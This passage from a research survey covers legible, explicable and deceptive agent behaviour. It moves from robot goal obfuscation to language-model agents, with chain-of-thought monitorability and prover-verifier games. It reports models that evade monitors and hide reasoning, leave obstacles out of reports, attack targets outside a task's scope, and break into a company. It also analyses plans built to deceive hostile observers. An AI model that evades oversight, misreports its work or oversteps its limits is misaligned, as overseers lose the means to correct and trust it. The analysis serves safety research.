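| Misled | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.75 |

When the models differ only in their goals, the deception score is the negative of the legibility score. The deception score is the same in the last two rows, although only the last observer has a definite false belief. Entropy differs between these two rows, but it is zero both for an observer who is certain of the truth and for one who is certain of a falsehood. A designer who wants to detect deception therefore needs both the deception score and entropy.

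The vocabulary is unsettled here too. Masters and Sardina, who study deceptive path planning, call showing a false goal "simulation" and hiding the true one "dissimulation". Yammanuru and colleagues follow this usage, but Chakraborti and colleagues reverse the two terms. Chakraborti and colleagues also write that a deceptive plan is always obfuscating, which is correct if obfuscation means any concealment of the true goal, but not if it means high entropy.

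Deception about a goal is hard to keep up if the observer sees everything. The agent still has to reach its true goal, and Sreedharan and colleagues note that this goal becomes the most probable one as the agent gets close to it. Research on hiding intentions therefore concentrates on observers who see only part of what happens.

### One framework for friends and enemies

The 2018 framework by Kulkarni and colleagues uses the same definitions for friendly and hostile observers. The observer knows the agent's actions and the candidate goals, but different actions can produce the same observation. After the agent finishes, the observer works out which final states fit the observations and which goals those states satisfy.

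A plan is k-ambiguous if at least k goals remain possible, and j-legible if at most j do. The framework has two matching notions for an observer who already knows the goal. An ℓ-diverse plan produces observations that fit at least ℓ clearly different plans, while an m-similar plan produces observations that fit at least m plans, all of which resemble one another. An m-similar plan is predictable in a looser sense than before, because the observer may not know the exact actions but can't be far wrong about them.

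Deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This is because the planner has to track the set of states that the observer considers possible. Ten true-or-false facts allow 1,024 states, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states.

In simulated tests, hiding a goal took more steps than revealing it. In the blocks domain, obfuscating plans averaged 9.3 observations and legible plans 6.9, because the obfuscating plans included actions that served only to hide the goal. In another domain, the averages were almost equal, at 6.9 and 6.8. Three of the 15 blocks problems had no legible solution, because no plan narrowed down the possible goals enough.

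An agent may also have a friend and an enemy watching at the same time, like a footballer who feints to fool an opponent while signalling to a teammate. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, score a plan for this situation by

goal difference = (goals left open for the enemy − goals left open for the friend) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of candidate goals. In their example, a truck delivers two of four parcels, two of which are at factory A and two at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. The friend can tell which factory a parcel came from, and the enemy can't. If the truck loads both parcels from A, the friend knows the pair and the enemy still has six possibilities, which gives the maximum score of 1. With one parcel from each factory, four pairs remain possible for the friend, and the score is 0.4.

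The planner can require that at least k goals remain possible from the enemy's point of view and at most j from the friend's. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that, if the goals are equally probable, the enemy can infer the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k, and the friend with a probability of at least 1/j.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the framework counts the possible goals without considering how likely each one is. If an enemy in the two-route example sees which route the robot takes but not where it ends up, both goals remain possible, since either route can lead to either goal, and the limit is one half. But an enemy who expects the robot to be roughly efficient would give B a probability of 0.98 after seeing it take the side passage. Kulkarni and colleagues reply that such reasoning would rank the goals wrongly because their agent need not be efficient.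 That may often be true, but it isn't true for every plan.

The method also requires the agent to know what each observer can detect, and the two observers must differ in this. If they receive the same observations and start with the same knowledge, the goal difference is always zero. In the three larger test domains, with five goals per problem, the average score was between 0.24 and 0.36, so the enemy was left with only about one goal more than the friend.

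### Motion that only some observers understand

Yammanuru and colleagues extended the problem to motion in 2026. Each observer sees only one region and has a motive between −1 (hostile) and +1 (friendly). Their planner, DUBIOUS, applies the legibility formula of Dragan and Srinivasa to the part of the path each observer can see. It looks for a path that scores high for friendly observers and low for hostile ones.

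The table gives legibility scores for a friendly and a hostile observer. In the first two rows, the regions they see partly overlap. In the last two, the hostile observer has a motive of only −0.25 and sees everything the friendly one sees.

| Scene and path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap, straight path | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Partial overlap, planned path | 0.539 | 0.294 |
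| Full overlap, straight path | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| Full overlap, planned path | 0.390 | 0.400 |

The robot can inform one observer and not the other when each sees something the other doesn't. When their views overlapped fully, the planned path was less clear to both, and the friendly observer understood it slightly less well than the hostile one. The truck example has the same limit.

In the scene with partial overlap, another path avoided the hostile region and scored 0.540 for the friend and 0 for the enemy. The zero is a convention for an observer who sees nothing. A real enemy would still have their initial belief, which would be 0.33 if three goals were equally likely. That is higher than the 0.294 for the path that crossed the region. All the scores were calculated with the formula, not measured with human observers. Yammanuru and colleagues expect that a real observer would learn to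 recognise a misleading movement if the robot repeated it.

### The argument that explicable behaviour deceives

An explicable agent is supposed to be on the observer's side, but Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour can count as deceptive. Their argument has three premises:

1. The observer's model of the agent, M_h^R, is false.
2. The agent chooses its behaviour to fit M_h^R.
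3. Behaviour that fits M_h^R strengthens the observer's belief in it.

The agent therefore strengthens a false belief. This is deception only if strengthening a false belief by design counts as deceiving, whatever the agent's purpose.

The first two premises describe the situation for which researchers developed explicable planning. The third follows from Bayes' rule whenever the observer has some doubt. For the scraping robot, for example, the corridor costs 9, not 6. Suppose the observer knows that the goal is B and thinks it possible but unlikely that the corridor costs 9.

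| Observer's belief | Before | After the corridor | After the side passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor costs 6 (false) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| The corridor costs 9 (true) | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Neither model explains the robot (M^0) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The robot makes the observer abandon a correct suspicion by taking the corridor. Taking the side passage would have confirmed the suspicion, and explicability would have been only slightly lower, at 0.85 instead of 0.90.

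The deception score supports the argument less well than Sreedharan and colleagues suggest. They note that an explicable plan scores as highly deceptive if the observer has never considered the true model, because that model then has a probability of zero. But its probability is zero whatever the robot does, so taking the side passage, the honest choice, gets the same score as taking the corridor. In such cases, the change in the observer's false belief is better evidence of deception. With priors of 0.90 for the false model and 0.10 for M^0, the belief that the corridor costs 6 rises to 0.94 if the robot takes the corridor and falls to 0.68 if it takes the side passage.

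### Three replies

One reply is that the behaviour is a harmless courtesy. Sreedharan and colleagues compare it to a white lie, since the agent only wants to make the interaction easier. This reply accepts all three premises but denies that the resulting deception is wrong. How convincing the reply is depends on what the observer does with the false belief. An observer who only wants an uneventful day loses little by wrongly thinking that the corridor suits the robot.

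Good intentions are not enough to justify deceiving someone, however. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies so that the user eats healthily. Even if the lies are kind, the assistant has decided which false beliefs are good for somebody else. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) put a similar choice to people in an imagined rescue operation, where a short untrue explanation would satisfy a puzzled teammate. They also asked whether people would choose differently if the teammate was likely to find out. That question is a reasonable test of whether a lie is harmless, because a lie that the teammate would resent discovering probably is not.

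A second reply is that the agent can consider only plans that are best in its own model, and use the observer's expectations to choose among them. Sreedharan and colleagues say that such an agent lies only by omission. The scraping robot would have to take the side passage rather than fit the observer's false belief, because the corridor costs it one unit more. But if both routes cost the robot 8, it could still take the corridor, and the observer would become more confident that the corridor costs 6.

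The third reply is that the agent can explain itself. Model reconciliation undermines the first premise by replacing false beliefs with true ones, but only because its designers required explanations to agree with the agent's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this requirement, the agent could give explanations it knows are false. Even a true explanation can leave other false beliefs in place, since planners usually search for the shortest one that suffices. Sreedharan and colleagues also consider explicable behaviour most useful when the agent can't communicate, and therefore can't explain itself.

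### When the observer has to know what the agent can do

The replies are hardest to defend when somebody relies on the false belief for safety. In the office example, the floor manager has to check that the robot works properly. Suppose the shortest way to the coffee leads through a storeroom. The robot can open the storeroom door, but the manager thinks there is only a 20% chance that it can. The robot takes the detour the manager expects, which costs 2 units more.

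A robot that couldn't open the door would always take the detour, whereas a robot that could open it would take the detour with a probability of 0.12 under noisy rationality. After seeing one detour, the manager lowers the probability that the robot can open the door from 0.20 to 0.03, and after seeing two, to below 0.004. The manager might then reasonably store dangerous chemicals behind the door.

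The detour is dangerous even if the robot means it as a courtesy, because the danger comes from what the manager does with the belief. Restricting the robot to its own best plans works better, since it sends the robot through the door and the manager learns the truth at once. But this works only if the door is already the better route for the robot. It can also fail if the designer adds a penalty for surprise to the robot's own objective, as some of the methods for learning agents do. If that penalty is above 2 units, the detour becomes the robot's best plan, and the restriction no longer excludes it.

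An explanation would solve the problem, but the usual methods would not produce one because they search for facts that make a surprising plan look reasonable, and the detour already looks reasonable to the manager. The robot would have to report its ability because the manager is relying on the robot not having it, whether or not the current plan needs explaining.

Legibility about the robot's abilities is a better aim in this case. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that legibility about a feature matters most when success depends on that feature. The robot could show the manager that it can open the door by opening it once while the manager is watching, preferably before anyone stores anything behind it.

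### Truth and belief

Legibility and the later notion of predictability require the observer to be right about the agent's goal, abilities or next actions. Explicable behaviour only has to fit the observer's beliefs, which may be wrong, and the same is true of behaviour that is predictable in the 2013 sense.

Legibility and predictability are defined against the truth, but this protects the observer from being misled only about what each score measures. The robot's detour around the storeroom could be perfectly legible about the coffee and perfectly predictable from the first step, and still mislead the manager into thinking that the door is a barrier.

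## Applying the three properties to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a command, and reads the result before choosing the next one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts both these actions and the model's text as the system's behaviour. Observers have only a record of this behaviour, whereas they can watch a robot arm move. The record can contain tool calls (requests to other software), edits to files, messages to the user and sometimes a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts).

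The observer is often another language model. Developers typically have one model review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes such a system at OpenAI, which alerts a person if it finds a problem that may need intervention. The person who asked for the work may read only the agent's final message.

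### Goals, costs and attention

In the two-route example, the observer knew both candidate goals, knew how much effort each route took and saw which one the robot chose. With a language-model agent, the observer may know none of this.

A request in ordinary language doesn't come with a short list of possible goals. An agent asked to fix a failing test might repair the program, switch the test off or follow an instruction hidden in a file. The request may also leave limits unstated. AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, would attack targets outside the task's scope in simulated security tasks. The model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, but much less often when the instructions prohibited everything they didn't list, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A goal in the planning formalism specifies only facts that must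 hold at the end, so it can't express a limit on how the agent gets there.

The cost is unclear too. An observer could count tool calls, minutes or changed lines of code, and each count ranks plans differently. Suppose the cost is the number of tool calls and β is 1. Under noisy rationality, a plan that reads eight files before an edit is then about 3,000 times less likely than one that edits at once, although most programmers would approve of the reading. The agent may also have no explicit cost. A planner minimises the cost in M^R, whereas a language model produces actions from patterns it learned in training, and nobody has written down an M^R for it.

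Legibility scores are higher when an agent's behaviour becomes clear early, which helps only an observer who is watching at that point. A user who returns after an hour and reads the closing message gets all their information at once, and the message may leave things out. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the related model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

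### A coding agent edits a configuration file

Suppose a test fails because the program tries to connect to a database at an old address. A user asks a coding agent to fix the test, and the agent first corrects the address in a configuration file. The user doesn't know the database has moved and expects the agent to start with the program's code.

Suppose the user initially assigns a probability of 0.80 to the agent repairing the fault, 0.15 to it merely silencing the test, and 0.05 to M^0, the case where neither model explains the agent. The user thinks the agent would start with a configuration file 5% of the time under repair, 40% under silencing and 10% under M^0. If the screen shows only the name of the edited file, Bayes' rule gives the first row of the table. In the second row, the screen shows the change itself, to which the user assigns a probability of 4% under repair, 1% under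 silencing and 0.1% under M^0.

| What the user sees | Belief in repair | Belief in silencing | Belief in M^0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the edited file | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Corrected address | 0.95 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |

The edit is legible if the user can see what changed. If the user sees only the file's name, they become less confident of the true goal than they were before the agent acted. A better display makes the same edit legible, whereas a robot has to move differently to be more legible.

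Whether the edit is explicable depends on the definition. It is inexplicable on the distance definitions, because it is far from the plan the user expected. On the Bayesian account it scores 0.95 even in the first row, because the goal of silencing the test would explain it well. On this account, then, a step can be explicable because it looks like cheating. To make the edit match what the user expects of an honest repair, the agent could first explain that the database has moved. It could also run the test before editing, which takes one tool call. Running the test is consistent with both goals, so it doesn't show which one the agent has, but it puts the error message on the screen before the edit.

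Predictability depends on what the agent still has to do. If the old address occurs only in this file, a user who knows the goal can expect the agent to run the test next. If the address occurs in three more files, the agent can edit them in six orders. The user may not care which, so a useful measure would count all six as one, much as Kulkarni and colleagues' m-similar plans allow for different actions. It would also have to treat differently worded edits as equivalent if they have the same effect. If correcting the address exposes a second fault, nobody may be able to predict the agent's remaining actions.

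### Text that a weaker checker can verify

Research on language models also uses "legibility" for text that people can follow or check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, point out that this differs from its meaning in robotics. In their work, one model, the prover, writes solutions to problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. The ideal has two parts:

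- **Completeness:** the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that tries to fool it.

Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score has no counterpart to soundness. It assumes that a robot heading for another goal moves in the usual way, efficiently but with some noise, and doesn't imitate a robot heading for the target.

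Kirchner and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics in repeated rounds. In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then learned to convince it, in either a "helpful" role that called for correct solutions or a "sneaky" role that called for incorrect ones. For a solution that the verifier scored above average, the reward was

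reward = s × (verifier's score − average score)

where s is 1 if the solution suits the role and −1 if it doesn't. Every other solution earned −1. The next verifier trained partly on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones.

To test legibility, the researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model only for correct answers raised its accuracy but made its solutions so strange that people judged them more slowly and less accurately. When a prover was trained with a verifier, people judged its helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting model. The prover solved far more problems than the starting model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". This loss is comparable to the extra distance of the side passage.

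Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, and the solutions were hard to read when the two had equal power. People also found sneaky solutions from later in training harder to catch, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

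*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other translates the solution into a form that a verifier can check, without changing the accuracy. The evidence for better legibility is qualitative, and measurements with people remain future work. For a coding agent, such a translator could make a finished change easier to check, but it wouldn't help the user recognise the agent's purpose while it is working.

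### Measuring whether reasoning stays readable

A solution written for a reader differs from the reasoning a model writes on its way to an answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores that reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility measures whether the user can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether it contains all the steps the user would need to reach the same answer. Reasoning in a foreign language scores 0 for legibility but can score 4 for coverage.

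Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, does the scoring. Emmons and colleagues first tested this scorer on reasoning they had deliberately damaged, for example by encoding the text or deleting important steps, and the scores fell as they should. They then applied it to correct answers on difficult benchmarks, because a model may solve an easy problem without needing the reasoning it writes. The table gives average scores as percentages of the maximum.

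| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

These scores are reassuring about 2025 models that answer hard questions. They don't cover agents that work through a long task, and they leave out every wrong answer. A second rater, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar results, but it could miss the same problems as the first. Emmons and colleagues also scored the raw reasoning rather than the summary that users often see.

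Reasoning that is complete in this sense can still leave out what influenced the model. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Zaman and Srivastava object that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful according to other measures.

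### Whether monitoring the reasoning still works

An agent can signal its goal through written reasoning instead of a detour. This adds no distance to the route, but the signal weakens as false statements become more common. Suppose the robot in the two-route example writes down its destination before the fork, and a robot bound for B always writes "B". If a robot bound for A writes "B" only 2% of the time, an observer who reads "B" and sees the robot enter the corridor assigns B a probability of 0.98, the same as if the robot had taken the side passage. If a robot bound for A writes "B" 20% of the time, the probability is 0.82, and at 60% it is 0.60.

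AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how well people or other systems can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it works as intended. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* measures it by multiplying the share of problem cases that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it lets through, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

Within a year, OpenAI became much more pessimistic about monitoring models' reasoning. In December 2025, its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than reading its actions and outputs alone, but might be fragile. In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor ability to alter their reasoning on request as reassuring. By September, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions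 in 60.9% of cases on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. Astra could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI relies on the same kind of monitoring for key evidence of Astra's good behaviour.

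Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. A monitor that sees only tool calls has to infer the agent's goal from its actions, as a person watching a silent robot would.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. It relied on two indirect measures, both of which OpenAI considers imperfect: how well a model performs without written reasoning and how well it can control that reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that in some separate tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. However, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. AISI's own tests also suggest that monitoring is getting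 harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. If it had also wrongly flagged 10% of harmless records in both conditions, its monitorability score would have fallen from 0.73 to 0.44. AISI warns that related models may share blind spots, but that alone can't explain the difference, since the same two models were used in both conditions. A plausible excuse in the reasoning might explain it, but OpenAI's account gives neither a cause nor the number of records.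 In other tests, researchers found problems in the reasoning that the actions alone did not reveal.

Monitoring has also worked outside simulations. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring system, which combines reasoning, tool use and signals from inside the model, flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran the new system on the record of a July incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alert at a point in the record more than 30 hours before the break-in. This replay is weaker evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong when it tested the system.

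### Readable reasoning and the next action

Clear reasoning doesn't always make the next action predictable. Suppose the coding agent compares three possible fixes without choosing one. A reader who finds them equally likely has a one-in-three chance of guessing the next edit, as with the three variants of the corridor. Emmons and colleagues deliberately don't penalise reasoning for exploring paths that the model later abandons. An agent that always runs the tests after an edit is easy to predict at that point, even if it writes no reasoning.

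*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. A clear explanation can evidently make people feel they understand a model much better than they do.

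That study concerned answers, not actions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring predictability. In that study, 29 people predicted an agent's next move before and after reading explanations, some of them written by a language model. No study seems to have used human observers to measure explicability, legibility and predictability for language-model agents. One could adapt Fisac and colleagues' experiment by showing programmers a coding agent's record up to its first edit and asking what the agent is trying to do and what it will do next.

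### Language models as stand-ins for people

An agent could use a language model to predict how a person would interpret its behaviour. If the model answers as people would, this might remove the need to collect ratings to learn M_h^R. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this with GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote 20 short situations, one for each combination of five settings and four kinds of behaviour: explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscatory. Each situation described a robot's plan and defined one property, and the models had to judge whether a human observer would find that the plan had it.

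One hundred people answered the same questions, 20 for each setting. GPT-4's results were close to theirs, and a statistical test found no significant difference. However, the test compared the overall distributions of answers, so GPT-4 and the participants could have made mistakes on different questions.

Verma and colleagues then added a sentence to each situation saying that the observer could not see the robot. The correct answer was now "can't say", which GPT-4 gave in only one of the 20 cases. It also did worse when the text mentioned a label that the observer could not read. A coding agent that relied on a language model to stand in for its user might act as if the user had seen the corrected address when the screen showed only the file's name.

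People did better in the one situation the researchers tested with a video. Of 20 new participants, 90% recognised a robot's step to the left as legible. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% chose "can't say" and the rest chose "no". But "no" is also defensible, since an observer who can't see the robot can't identify its goal. The researchers also didn't test people on the other 19 altered situations. In a further test, GPT-4 changed its answers when asked the same question ten times. The published result comes from the setting that makes its output most random, so the changes are weak evidence of confusion.

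The GPT-4 version that Verma and colleagues used dates from September 2023, so its errors don't show how a current model would do. Stand-ins still need to be checked against people, though. In the 2026 study of self-explanations, a language model acting as judge matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two equally common answers. Kirchner and colleagues had more encouraging results, as solutions that were easier for their small verifiers to check were also easier for people. But those verifiers stood in for someone checking a sum, which doesn't require estimating what that person can see or expects the agent to do.
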